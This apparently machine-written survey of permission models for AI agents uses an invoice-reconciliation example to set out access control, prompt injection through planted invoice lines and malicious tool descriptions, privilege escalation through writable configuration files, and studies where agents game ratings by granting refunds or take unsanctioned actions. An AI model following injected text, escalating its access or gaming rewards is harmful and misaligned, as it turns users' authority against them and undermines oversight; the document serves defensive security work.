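# Permission models for tools, plugins and generated code used or created by AI agents

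## Tools, plugins, generated code and the basics of access control

An AI agent is a language model combined with a program that lets it plan, call tools and act over many steps. A permission model specifies which files, services and programs the agent may use, how and on whose behalf, and which component enforces those limits. Most of the ideas behind permission models come from the shared computers of the 1960s and 1970s, whose operating systems had to keep one user's program away from another user's data. These ideas are harder to apply to agents because an agent chooses its own steps as it works and can write and run new programs.

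### One request from start to finish

Suppose an accounts clerk asks an agent to reconcile September's invoices with the firm's outgoing bank payments and email the finance manager a list of mismatches. The clerk states the goal, and the agent decides which files to open, in what order, and with which programs.

A language model can only produce text. The program around it, called the harness, holds its instructions, memory and tools and carries out its calls. A tool is an operation outside the model, such as reading a file or sending mail, that the model can call by name with arguments. If a clerk asks an agent to process some invoices, the harness gives the model its standing instructions, the clerk's request and a description of each available tool. The model outputs a structured call that names the file-reading tool and gives the path of the first invoice. The file is not read until the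 harness parses this call and runs the operation, using whatever credentials it holds (often the clerk's own). The harness then adds the text of the invoice to the model's input, and the model produces its next call. The loop repeats until the model returns a final answer.

In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) treat the call as the point where authorization has to happen. They define a call broadly, as any request through the model that makes an outside system read, write, compute, transmit or act on information, so even a harmless-looking read counts.

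Other software enters this loop at different points. The firm keeps its payment records in an online accounting service, which the harness reaches through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which servers offer tools to agents. The server supplies descriptions of its tools, and the harness presents them to the model alongside the built-in ones. A call to one of the server's tools runs inside the server, where the harness cannot monitor it. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. They also cite separate work which found that MCP servers often run with broad access to their host machines.

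A plugin is an installable package that adds tools, instructions or event-triggered commands to an agent. The firm's accounting plugin might include the MCP connection and a command that runs whenever a new invoice arrives, without any call from the model. A skill is a reusable package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. The firm's skill might contain its procedure for matching part payments and a script for converting currencies.

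An agent may need totals from a supplier's invoices, but the invoices are scans in an odd layout that none of its tools can read. It writes a forty-line script to extract the totals and calls the tool that runs programs. The harness handles this as a single call, although the script may open three hundred files without making a separate call for any of them. If the agent saves the script to reuse in October, another agent may load it then as though someone had installed it. Tools, plugins, skills, scripts and configuration files are all artefacts, and an artefact is agent-made if an agent wrote or changed it. Agent-made artefacts lack several things that permission schemes for installed software rely on.

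### Subjects, objects and authority

The basic vocabulary draws heavily on a study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) uses "subject" for anything that can access resources, such as a user or a running program, and "object" for anything a subject can access: data, devices, programs and other subjects. A matrix has a row for each subject and a column for each object, and each cell lists the subject's rights to that object. A right is a kind of operation, such as read, write or execute. A permission is one allowed operation on one resource or class of resources, such as reading the September invoices. Part of the matrix for the clerk's request might look like this.

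| Subject | September invoices | Payment records | Mismatch list | Outgoing mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | read, write | read, write | read, write | to anyone |
| Agent, for this task | read | read | create, write | to the finance manager |
| Extraction script | read | none | none | none |

The script has a row because it is a subject once it runs. It also needs a column, which the table leaves out, because it is an object when the agent writes it and when something starts it. Programs in conventional systems have the same double role, but a developer or an administrator usually fills in the column.

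The agent's row comes from a grant. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) defines a grant as the delegation of part of a user's authority to an agent under stated conditions, within the limits of the organisation's policy. The paper distinguishes this from an approval, in which a user or designated reviewer explicitly confirms a sensitive operation or expands the grant. It also notes that a valid permission at one boundary does not establish permission at the next. The agent may read the scanned invoices, but sending them to an outside text-recognition service would disclose the suppliers' bank details to another company, so it needs separate permission.

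A subject's authority is everything it can in fact access or bring about, which can go beyond the permissions in its row and be hard to work out. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrated the difficulty in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) by asking whether there is any way that an imaginary user, O'Hara, could access file X. Looking up O'Hara's access to the file does not settle the question, since he may be able to change the file's access rules, or change who may change them, and so on. Similarly, the agent in the table has no permission to make payments, but it has the authority to make them if the folder where it creates its list also holds the scripts that a nightly payment job executes.

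Authentication establishes who is making a request, but it does not answer these questions. Surapani and colleagues stress that the person who asked for the task, the model that chose the action, the program that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be different entities. A valid login shows the accounting service that the request came from the firm's agent, but not that the clerk delegated this particular operation, which is a matter of authorization.

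### Who sets the rules, and what they depend on

The matrix does not specify who may fill it in. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines discretionary access control as a scheme in which the creator of an object may change its access controls. For example, the clerk can share the mismatch list with a colleague by adding the colleague's name to the list's access controls. Any program running under the clerk's account, including the agent, can usually do the same.

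Mandatory access control takes this choice away from owners. NIST, the US standards institute, gives the example of military secrecy, where a document's owner cannot decide who has a top-secret clearance or whether to downgrade the document from top secret to secret. The firm could set a central rule that no program that has read bank details may open an outside connection, and neither the clerk nor the agent could lift it, even for files they had created. Such rules commonly depend on labels, which are security attributes attached to subjects and objects.

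Role-based and attribute-based control describe what a rule takes into account, and an organisation can combine either with discretionary or mandatory control. A role-based rule attaches permissions to a job, so that every accounts clerk may read invoices, for example. Attribute-based control, as defined by Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014), evaluates attributes of the subject, the object, the requested operation and sometimes the surrounding conditions against a policy. Such a policy might let an agent read an invoice if the invoice belongs to the department of the agent's user and the month's accounts are still open. Attribute-based control suits agents better because a task is narrower than a job, but an agent that can edit the department field on an invoice can give itself access.

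An access list is kept with the object and lists the users allowed to access it, whereas a capability is an unforgeable token, held by the subject, that identifies a resource and grants the right to use it in a stated way. ("Capability" here does not refer to what a model is able to do.) The harness could run the extraction script under the clerk's account and pass it the name of a folder. If it instead gave the script a read-only capability for the September folder and nothing else, the script would have no way even to refer to the payroll.

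### Least privilege, complete mediation and the reference monitor

Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for protection mechanisms, and later work on agents relies most on two of them. Least privilege means that every program and user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires, which limits the damage from an accident or error. Complete mediation requires a check of authority for every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. If a clerk withdrew the agent's access halfway through the task, such a system could let the agent continue. A further principle, fail-safe defaults, refuses access unless the rules allow it. Mistakes in a list of what is allowed tend to be noticed because they block legitimate work, while mistakes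 in a list of what is forbidden tend to let an access through unnoticed.

For an agent, least privilege does not specify a fixed set of permissions for a task, because the permissions needed depend on the plan the agent chooses. Zhou and Zhang compare a plan that processes records locally with one that retrieves a larger dataset and sends it to a hosted service. The second plan may need all of its permissions, even though the task could be done without them. Limiting permissions to what the agent's proposed plan needs therefore misses the larger reduction that could come from choosing a different plan.

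Anderson's reference monitor is a component that implements complete mediation. It checks every reference by a program to other programs, data or devices against a list of authorised types of reference. Anderson set three requirements: the mechanism must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely. He was concerned about users with legitimate access who could write and run arbitrary programs. He argued that a barrier around the whole system is no defence against such users, so the control has to sit where programs execute. An agent with a tool for running scripts is in the same position as those users, whether or not anyone intends harm.

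Anderson applied his requirements to a commercial system of the day and found that it failed them. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but not when the operating system's supervisor acted on the program's behalf, and the supervisor, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, was far too large to analyse. A harness can fail in similar ways. If it checks the tool call that runs the extraction script but then lets the script open files freely, most of the accesses that matter go unchecked. If the agent can write to the configuration file that lists its own permissions, the mechanism is not tamper-proof either.

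### Confused deputies and prompt injection

Even when every access check works as designed, the outcome can be wrong. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

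A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that a less privileged party can misuse. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who had started it and its own licence. The compiler had no way to specify which one to use for a given write. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, but soon found that some applications needed more than two. Capabilities remove the ambiguity. The compiler holds one for the statistics file, and the user gives it another for the output. A user without a capability for the billing file therefore cannot direct the compiler to write to it.

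An agent acts for its user and takes instructions in ordinary language. Prompt injection is text placed in the agent's input that makes it follow someone else's instructions. For example, a dishonest supplier could add a line to an invoice telling the reader to forward the payment records to an outside address. The harness puts that line into the same input as the clerk's request, and the model may respond by calling the mail tool. Surapani and colleagues classify this as a form of the confused deputy problem, in which the agent uses the user's authority to carry out instructions from untrusted content. The invoice folder is therefore both a resource to protect and a possible source of hostile input.

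Hardy's remedy only partly works for AI agents. In the compiler, statistics and debugging output came from separate places in the code, so a programmer could attach the right capability to each. A model has no such separate places, and anything it has read may influence anything it requests. Capabilities still limit what can happen as a result. If the agent's only mail capability reaches the finance manager, the supplier's line can at worst cause the agent to send the manager an unwanted message.

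### Why an instruction in the prompt is not an access control

The firm could write into the agent's standing instructions that it must never mail anyone outside. This instruction makes a bad call less likely, but it can't stop a call the model has already produced, because the harness will carry out any call that the tool and the credentials allow. The instruction fails each of Anderson's requirements: other text in the same input may override it, scripts run without being checked against it, and nobody can test how a model will interpret it across all possible inputs.

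Leaving a limit both unstated and unenforced is riskier still. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, ran a cyber challenge with internet access deliberately open and the developers' misuse filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Nobody had specifically told the agents to avoid such uses of the network. No agent escaped the sandbox, so *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) calls this a failure of authority rather than of containment, because the agents had access to more than the testers meant to authorise.

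Text in the prompt cannot widen a grant either. Zhou and Zhang contrast a trusted directory, which identifies Alice as the partner contact the grant already permits, with a retrieved document containing a request to copy in Bob. The agent may use the directory to fill in a choice the user has authorised, but copying in Bob would be a new disclosure, which only someone with the power to expand the grant can approve. Zhou and Zhang add that restricting the format of a source's answer does not help. If a workflow lets a source reply only "yes" or "no" when asked whether a draft may leave the organisation, the reply carries very little information but can still release confidential data, so the system has to establish that the source was entitled to decide.

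## How agent-made tools and code differ from conventional software

When a firm installs an accounting program, its permission system can rely on facts about how the program was made and installed. A known company wrote it, somebody tested and released a fixed version, and an administrator decided to install it. A forty-line script that an AI agent writes to read scanned invoices has no such history. The script may work well, but a permission rule based on vendor, version or time of installation cannot be applied to it.

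### How agents build tool libraries

Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays Minecraft, was an early example of an agent that made its own tools. It wrote small programs for tasks in the game and saved them in a library for later use. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng et al., 2025) describes how this library kept expanding through trial and error. A faulty program could do little more than set back Voyager's progress in the game.

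Later systems work on real files and accounts. Gao and colleagues describe Alita and Live-SWE-Agent, which write a tool when they lack one or search open-source repositories for code. In CREATOR, the model first designs a general function, such as one that averages temperatures over any number of days, and then decides how to apply it to a particular city and week. SkillWeaver analyses records of tasks that people or agents completed successfully and turns the steps into reusable functions.

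*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng et al., 2026) divides the growth of a tool library into four operations: create, select, refine and reuse. In the invoice example, the agent creates the extraction script in September and selects it from its library in October. When a supplier changes its invoice layout and the script fails, the agent refines it. Later a purchasing agent reuses the script on quotations, which nobody had in mind when the first agent wrote it.

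Gao and colleagues explain that agents refine a tool's description as well as its code, because they rely on the description to understand what the tool does and how to call it. Some libraries grow to hundreds or thousands of tools, which makes the right one hard to find. An edit to a description can therefore change which program an agent runs, even if the programs stay the same.

None of the four operations removes a tool. Lin and colleagues argue that a dangerous tool that proves useful will stay in the library permanently. This is too strong, since an administrator can delete the tool, but someone has to notice the danger first. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) add that success on one task is evidence that a tool is useful but does not authorise wider reuse. The purchasing agent is not authorised to run the extraction script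 on confidential bids just because the script has worked well on invoices.

### The author is a program under the user's account

The agent runs under the clerk's account, so the operating system records the clerk as the owner of the extraction script, even though the clerk has never read it. A software vendor can answer complaints, issue corrections and lose customers over a bad product, and a firm can use the vendor's record to decide how far to trust it. None of this applies to the agent, and Lin and colleagues point out that its tools have no external audit trail.

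Under discretionary access control, owning the script also lets the agent make it executable or share it with other users without asking anyone. If the firm lets staff run their own scripts but not strangers' programs, the agent's script counts as the clerk's own.

A system has to identify agent-made files before it can treat them differently. It can run the agent under a separate identity or have the harness record which files the agent wrote. The record has to survive copying and renaming, and the agent must not be able to edit it.

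### Untrusted pages can end up inside a tool

Suppose the agent looks up the supplier's invoice format, finds a help page with a code sample, and copies six lines into its script. Those lines might also send each invoice to an outside address. The script file belongs to the clerk, and its ordinary permissions don't record that the lines came from a stranger's page.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether models notice malicious code before turning it into a tool. They inserted malicious code into eight popular open-source projects to make 371 samples, gave the samples to six models as text, and counted how often each model refused to package them as tools. Qwen3-235B refused the most, at 7.28% of the samples. GPT-4o refused one sample (0.27%).

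Adding an instruction to assess a project's safety before packaging it raised refusals to 69.0% for Qwen3-235B and from 2.70% to 68.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models could evidently recognise much of the unsafe code when told to look for it. They still packaged almost a third of the samples, so the agent's own judgement is a weak basis for admitting code. A permission system would do better to check what the agent had read before it wrote a tool, and to restrict the tool if any of that material was untrusted.

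The same text can also become more dangerous as an agent stores and reuses it. Chen and colleagues observe that text may be harmless as input to one task, unsafe once the agent saves it to memory, and a critical risk once it becomes part of a skill that can call tools. A check when the agent first reads the text cannot establish that every later use is safe.

### Instructions need no execute permission

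File systems commonly have separate permissions for reading a file and executing it. An agent needs only read permission to follow a skill's written instructions. If the firm's invoice skill contains the sentence "attach the full payment history to every query", the agent may follow it as soon as the harness adds the file to its input. If an administrator removes execute permission from every file in the skills folder, some scripts will no longer start directly, but the agent can still read and follow the sentence.

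Instructions are also hard to check in advance. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) rates conventional tools, whose schemas specify what arguments a call may contain, as verifiable before use. It rates skills as only partly verifiable because a skill combines instructions, tool declarations and procedures whose effect depends on the agent's situation.

Badhe and colleagues propose a containment rule under which a skill may activate only if every tool it declares is permitted at that moment. The rule can be written as T(s) ⊆ P(x), where T(s) is the set of tools that skill s declares and P(x) is the set permitted in the agent's current state x. A skill that declares a payment tool could not activate during the clerk's task, because the task does not include payments.

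The rule limits which tools a skill can have the agent use, but not what the agent does with them. Following the sentence about payment history requires only the tools for reading records and sending mail, and the task permits both, so the disclosure would satisfy the rule. Preventing it requires limits on the data and the recipient as well as on the tool.

Chen and colleagues distinguish permission to store an item from "activation authority", the right of a stored item to influence a later decision or action. For example, the firm may want its agent to keep and quote a supplier's terms and conditions without ever treating them as instructions.

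### Writing, loading and running in one session

Before an installed program runs, its developers have usually tested it and published a version, and a store or an administrator may have examined it. The agent, however, can write its extraction script at 10:02, run it at 10:03 and rewrite it at 10:04. A manifest (a machine-readable list of the permissions a program needs) depends on somebody having time to compare it with the program before the program runs. The agent could write both the manifest and the program without anyone checking either.

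Some systems check a skill before they store it. According to Badhe and colleagues, Voyager and SkillRL use unit tests, which run a program on set examples, while AutoSkill and EvoSkill ask a language model to judge the skill. A unit test can confirm that a script extracts the right total from ten invoices, but it will not reveal that the script also reads the payroll unless someone thought to test for that.

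An existing security check may also be in the wrong place. Lin and colleagues studied Hermes, an open-source agent framework designed to modify itself, in 40 attack scenarios they devised. They report that all 40 payloads persisted, and that the framework's security scanner blocked only one attack on the route by which Hermes changes itself. A payload that persists has not necessarily done harm, but a firm that buys a framework with a scanner should ask whether the scanner covers the files the agent writes.

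Loading code can also run it, even when a person is supposed to decide between the two steps. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes two flaws in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that arose when a user opened an untrusted project. One could let the project's code run before the user accepted the trust dialog. The other could send out data, including access keys, before the user confirmed. Updates have fixed both flaws, but the flaws show that loading needs its own check, which has to finish before any file in the project takes effect.

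### A stored skill changes the agent that wrote it

A conventional program can save a file without changing how the program itself works, but an agent that saves a skill may behave differently the next time the harness loads that skill, even though the model is the same. Shao and colleagues measured this in SE-Agent, a coding agent that writes down strategies from past work. They ran it on Qwen3-Coder-480B for three rounds of SWE-Bench Verified, a collection of real software-repair tasks, and then asked it for harmful code.

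The agent refused 99.4% of these requests without the strategies it had saved during ordinary repair work, but only 54.4% with them in its input. The rate of successful harmful requests rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Adding a note that told the agent to treat its memories as reference material raised refusals to 66.9%. Because the comparison agent had no notes at all, the results do not show whether the content of the strategies caused the drop or whether any long stretch of coding advice would have done the same.

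The change can also be sudden. In a customer service simulation, Shao and colleagues tested an agent every ten rounds and found that its behaviour was stable until it collapsed at round 60. The logs showed that the agent had received a high rating shortly before for granting one unreasonable refund. It then treated refunds as a way to earn good ratings. An administrator who approved the agent after testing it at round 50 would have had no warning.

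An agent with write access to a skills folder can change how it behaves later, as well as how any other agent that loads from the folder behaves. This access deserves more caution than write access to a folder of reports. Because the agent can change, an approval applies only to the agent as it was when approved, which leaves open what authority it should keep after a change.

### Sound tools, unsafe reuse

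All of this can go wrong without hostile text. Shao and colleagues constructed 25 pairs of tasks, each based on a different known type of software weakness. The first task in each pair gave the agent a reason to write a tool, such as one that unpacks an archive into a chosen folder. The second put the agent in a riskier situation, such as unpacking an archive that might place files outside that folder. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged whether the agent had handled the second task safely.

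The eight models tested were unsafe in 56% to 76% of cases, or 65.5% on average. That average includes 34.5% of cases where the stored tool itself was flawed. In the other 31%, the tool was sound but the agent used it unsafely, typically by leaving out a check between steps, so a perfect scan of every new tool would have missed these failures.

In one of the paper's hand-made examples, an agent wrote a tool to remove personal details from customer data, using a fixed list of details such as names and phone numbers. The agent later ran the tool on medical data, where age and postal code can be enough to identify a patient. The tool, working as written, left both in. A reasonable permission would have limited the tool to customer records.

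Each model was tested on only 25 cases, so a single case moves its score by four percentage points. The judge was one of the language models tested, and it had the lowest unsafe rate. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. The experiment compares models only with one another, so it cannot show that agents write worse tools than people do. Shao and colleagues suggest scanning each tool before storing it and having a second model check it again when it is reused, but they did not test this.

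### What older kinds of code already taught

A sceptic could argue that little of this is new. The kernel, the core of the operating system, still carries out every file access, process start and network connection, no matter who wrote the program requesting it. Older technology has also raised similar problems. Office documents can contain macros, small programs that run with the authority of whoever opens the document. Browsers download strangers' scripts and run them at once, without installation. Just-in-time compilers produce machine code while a program is running and execute it immediately.

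This answer is right about confinement. Browsers run scripts from unknown authors as soon as they load, so they restrict what any script can reach. Restricting the extraction script to the September invoices would confine it in the same way, however quickly the agent wrote it. Manifests and reviews are less effective when code is released quickly and has no vendor, but this restriction works just as well.

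Recent evidence strengthens the case for enforcing limits in the kernel. Many agent users rely on denylists, which forbid particular commands. Rashidi reports on ShellSieve, a system that tested 1,709 real denylists by having a language model propose ways around them and then running the proposals. Depending on the type of bypass, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile. An agent that can write code can express the same operation in many ways, and a kernel rule that protects a payroll file applies to all of them.

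The older examples are less similar to agent-made code in other respects. A browser can restrict a script based on the site it came from, but a script that an agent writes after reading six pages has no single origin. A just-in-time compiler translates an existing program, whereas an agent decides what the program will do. Blocking macros works because software can tell them apart from the surrounding text, but nothing comparable separates instructions from descriptions in a skill, since the model reads both as text.

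Macro viruses are the closest conventional equivalent to an agent's stored skills, because some copied themselves into the template used for every new document. But they left a program that a scanner could look for. A saved strategy can be a paragraph of sensible coding advice, with no forbidden operation in it, and still change how the agent answers an unrelated request. Agent-made tools and code therefore still differ from conventional software in the mixed origin of the code, the power of plain text to direct the agent, and the effect of stored material on the agent itself.

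*Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (Nichols, Nevo and Greaves, 2025), a report from Palo Alto Networks, RAND and Schmidt Sciences, calls the underlying difficulty an "abstraction mismatch". Operating-system controls deal with well-defined things such as processes, users, files and ports, without information about context or intent, whereas an agent chooses its actions based on the meaning of what it reads. When the harness contacts the accounting service, the kernel handles an encrypted connection to an approved address. It cannot determine whether the message inside looks up an invoice or deletes one, or whether the clerk wanted either.

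The report came from an expert workshop and has not been formally peer reviewed. Its argument is conceptual, but some measurements are consistent with it. Rashidi describes a benchmark of 500 harmless scenarios that measured how often agents did things nobody had asked for. For Claude Code, the rate rose from 0.0% to 17.1% when the researchers removed the sentence stating the task's limits. The agent had permission for these actions, so no access check would have stopped them.

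Nichols and colleagues still call operating-system controls "essential" for protecting the machine, but they want further checks in the harness, at the interfaces to outside services and in the rules for data access. Their claim that access controls are static goes too far, because attribute-based rules can already take the current task into account. But such rules work only if some component supplies the attributes, and the kernel has no information about what the clerk asked for.

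Nichols and colleagues also see a possible advantage in generated code. If an agent had to write its actions as a program instead of carrying them out one at a time, software could examine the whole program before any of it ran, and might prove that it never contacts an outside address. They regard this as a research task because the review would have to be fast and flexible as well as reliable.

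### How little work covers agent-made code

Rashidi sorted 39 papers on execution security for agents, published between 2023 and 2026, into 17 categories. Six papers are on access control, five on isolation, one on static analysis of agent-generated code, and one on the packaging of skills and plugins. By contrast, Badhe and colleagues compared 19 systems for creating or improving skills.

The count of one somewhat exaggerates the gap. Rashidi put each paper in a single category based on its main mechanism, so a paper on access control that also deals with plugins is counted only under access control. His initial search terms included "sandbox", "access control" and "Model Context Protocol", but not "skill" or "plugin", though he widened the search as he went. Chen and colleagues found far more papers on self-evolving agents by searching more broadly.

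SecureVibeBench tests five coding agents with five language models on 105 C and C++ programming tasks based on real vulnerabilities from 41 open-source projects. The best combination produced code that was both correct and secure in 23.8% of cases. This is a good reason not to trust generated code merely because of the agent that wrote it, but the tasks involve code for software projects, not tools that an agent keeps for its own use.

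The packaging paper follows skills from creation through distribution and deployment to execution. It identifies 17 threat scenarios and checks them against five confirmed incidents. According to Rashidi's summary, the worst problems are in the design of the frameworks: they do not separate data from instructions, they let one approval last indefinitely, and their marketplaces require no security review. Marketplace review would help with skills from other people, but a skill that the agent writes and loads itself never reaches a marketplace, so it has to be checked on the machine where the agent works.

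## The rights to create, read, modify, load and invoke

The usual file permissions to read, write and execute are too coarse for an agent's artefacts. They do not separate reading a skill from following it, and write permission usually covers both adding a new file and changing one that is already approved. Five rights make the necessary distinctions: create, read, modify, load and invoke.

### What each right allows

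The right to create allows a subject to add a new artefact in a particular place, such as a script in the agent's working folder. The place matters because many harnesses look for skills and settings in folders with set names, and a new file there can take effect without any further step. Agents can create subjects too, since a main agent often starts sub-agents to handle parts of its task. If the right to create is too wide, the firm loses track of which programs and agents are working for it. *Right to History* (2026), a design for recording what agents do, allows only humans to create agents. Each new agent comes with a list of what it may write to, and the system rejects anything outside the list. Agents can also obtain resources from elsewhere, for example by opening an account with an online service. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) proposes a separate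 decision to activate each new account or credential before the agent may use it.

The right to read lets a subject obtain an artefact's contents. Granting it too widely exposes the firm's confidential information. Configuration files often contain access keys, and an agent that has read a key can repeat it in any later message or tool call.

The right to modify allows a subject to change an existing artefact, including its description and its list of permissions. If this right is too broad, subjects can change artefacts that have already been reviewed, and the reviews no longer apply. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness from Amazon that ties approval to a file's exact contents. An agent may edit a build file, which lists the commands for compiling a program, but only a person can approve the file. The approval is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the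 contents that the person read, so any later edit cancels it.

Some harnesses enforce limits on modification for only some of their agents. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) sorts agents into permission tiers, and a program checks that agents in the "scribe" tier write only to declared paths. The check does not restrict agents in other tiers, including those with command-line access. For one such agent, only the prompt forbids changing the version-control program's settings or the commands it runs automatically.

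The right to load allows a subject to bring an artefact into use. When an agent loads a skill, the skill's text enters the agent's context, the input from which the model produces its next output. When it loads a tool, the tool's name and description are added to the list of tools the model can call. If this right is too broad, the agent can load text written by strangers, and that text can steer what it does.

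The right to invoke allows a subject to run an artefact with particular arguments, such as running the extraction script on the September folder. If this right is too broad, the agent can change files, send messages or spend money in ways the task does not require.

### Text can do harm as soon as an agent loads it

Loading a tool can expose an agent to attack even if the tool never runs. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) warns that a malicious MCP server can attack an agent before the agent calls any of the server's tools, by putting instructions for the model in the tool descriptions. *MCPTox* (2025), a benchmark for this kind of attack, distinguishes it from attacks through a tool's output, which reach the model only after the tool has run. A permission check on each call can keep out harmful output by refusing to run the tool, but by then the model has already read any harmful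 description.

A tool with a harmful description needs no useful permissions of its own. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a component with no access to files or mail can lead the model to use other, trusted tools that have that access. This is another case of the confused deputy. For example, a currency converter's description could lead the agent to email payment records with its other tools, even if the converter never runs.

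A harness that refuses calls to a tool but still lists it denies the right to invoke but not the right to load. Some harnesses deny both together. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that OpenCode hides a tool from the model when its rules deny the tool completely. Eisenach and colleagues' harness likewise offers the model only the tools its grant covers.

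An artefact that changes also needs to be checked again before it is loaded. A server can present a harmless description for the user to approve, then replace it later. *Compositional Threat Analysis* recommends storing a hash of each approved description and asking for approval again if the description changes.

A skill can involve both the right to load and the right to invoke, because it packages instructions with scripts. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), a safety analysis of the agent OpenClaw, notes that the model reads a skill's instructions and can in principle reject them, whereas the scripts run directly on the machine. Most of the models in the analysis ran the scripts without examining them, though GPT-5.4 occasionally read a suspicious one and refused to run it. The model's judgement therefore offers some protection when it loads text but usually none when it invokes a script,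 so the limits on a script have to come from outside the model.

### A worked access matrix

In this hypothetical example, a firm's main agent reconciles invoices and passes the scanned ones to a sub-agent, which writes a script to extract their data. A third-party plugin connects the main agent to the accounting service and updates the skill file that explains how to match payments. A human operator installs plugins and starts the harness. The harness's configuration contains the agents' permissions and some commands that run at start-up.

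| Subject | Generated script | Installed plugin | Skill file | Harness configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | read, load, invoke | load, invoke | read, load | read, modify |
| Sub-agent | create, read, modify | none | read, load | none |
| Third-party plugin | none | read, load | read, modify | none |
| Human operator | read | create, read, modify | create, read, modify | create, read, modify, load |

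The plugin is both a subject and an object, and it loads its own files when it starts. The operator's right to load the configuration means that the start-up commands run under the operator's account. Each entry has a plausible purpose. The main agent may modify the configuration so that it can register new tools, and the plugin may modify the skill so that its vendor can send updates.

Each subject can do more than the table shows, because rights combine. If a subject may modify an artefact that a more privileged subject loads or invokes, it can choose what the more privileged subject reads or runs, and so gains that subject's authority.

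Let R(x) be the permissions in subject x's row, and let E(x) be x's effective permissions, which start as R(x). If E(x) contains the right to modify an object, and R(y) contains the right to load or invoke that object, then E(x) gains all of R(y). The calculation applies this rule to every subject in rounds and ends when a round adds nothing.

The sub-agent starts with five permissions, one of which is to modify the script. The main agent may invoke the script, so the first round adds the main agent's permissions and brings the sub-agent's total to 11. These now include the right to modify the configuration, which the harness loads under the operator's account. The second round therefore adds the operator's permissions, which gives the sub-agent all 18 permissions in the table. The permissions in the other rows grow in the same way.

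| Subject | Permissions given | After round 1 | After round 2 | Final total if the main agent cannot modify the configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 9 | 16 | 18 | 8 |
| Sub-agent | 5 | 11 | 18 | 10 |
| Third-party plugin | 4 | 13 | 18 | 12 |
| Human operator | 11 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

A third round adds nothing, so the calculation stops. Every subject can in effect do everything in the table, although the operator never gave the sub-agent or the plugin any right over the configuration.

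Removing just the main agent's right to modify the configuration cuts the path to the operator. The last column shows the results recalculated without that right. Only the operator can then change the configuration or the installed plugin. If the operator instead stopped the plugin from modifying the skill file, the plugin would keep only three permissions, but both agents would still reach all 18 permissions.

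The cut does not protect the main agent, because the plugin can still direct it through the skill file and the sub-agent can still direct it through the script. To block direction through the skill file, the operator could review skill updates before they take effect. To block direction through the script, the operator could let the main agent invoke only an approved version, identified by its hash. Alternatively, the harness could run the script with fewer permissions than the main agent has.

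The calculation assumes the worst case, in which a subject follows every instruction in the artefact. Eisenach and colleagues make the same assumption about an agent that reads hostile text. A real model will sometimes refuse, so the totals are upper limits rather than predictions. They also count all permissions equally, although the right to modify the configuration is more useful to an attacker than several rights to read.

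*Scanning the Harness* (2026) notes that coding agents differ in their rules for loading, inheritance and permissions, even where they recognise the same file formats. An administrator filling in such a table for a real system must therefore check which agents load each instruction file.

An entry can also be wrong because the harness blocks only one way of exercising a right. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing et al., 2026) examined 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the working folder, in three coding agents. OpenCode's planning mode blocks the file-editing tool but leaves the command line available, and it could produce the same 537 outcomes as the normal mode. An entry of "cannot modify" for that mode would therefore be wrong. Gemini CLI's planning mode removes the command line, which reduced the possible outcomes from 552 to 76. These counts are lower bounds for the product versions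 tested, since the researchers may have missed some routes.

### Why configuration files need the strictest rule

In the worked example, the most valuable right to remove was the right to modify the configuration. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* makes removing this right mandatory for all agents. The company's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, advises blocking every write by an agent to a configuration file, even inside the agent's own working folder, where it can otherwise write freely. The user should not be able to approve exceptions at the agent's request. The only acceptable way to change such a file is for the user to edit it directly.

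NVIDIA's reasons concern what these files can do once loaded. Hooks contain commands that run on certain events, such as when the user submits a prompt. The settings for a local MCP server contain the command that starts it. Skills can include scripts, and instruction files influence the agent in every later session. Hooks and server start-up commands often run outside the sandbox, the restricted environment that confines the agent's other programs. A harmful configuration file in a shared project can also spread to everyone who copies the project.

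One reason to refuse even approved exceptions is that, as NVIDIA observes, people who see many approval requests start to accept them without reading. Unlike a mistaken approval for one email, a mistaken approval for a configuration file can affect every later session. NVIDIA bases its advice on its red team's experience and gives no measurements of how many attacks the rule prevents.

A drawback of the rule is that an agent could not add to its own skill library, because NVIDIA counts skills among the protected files. A firm could let the agent write draft skills in a folder that nothing loads from, and have a person move the useful ones into the library.

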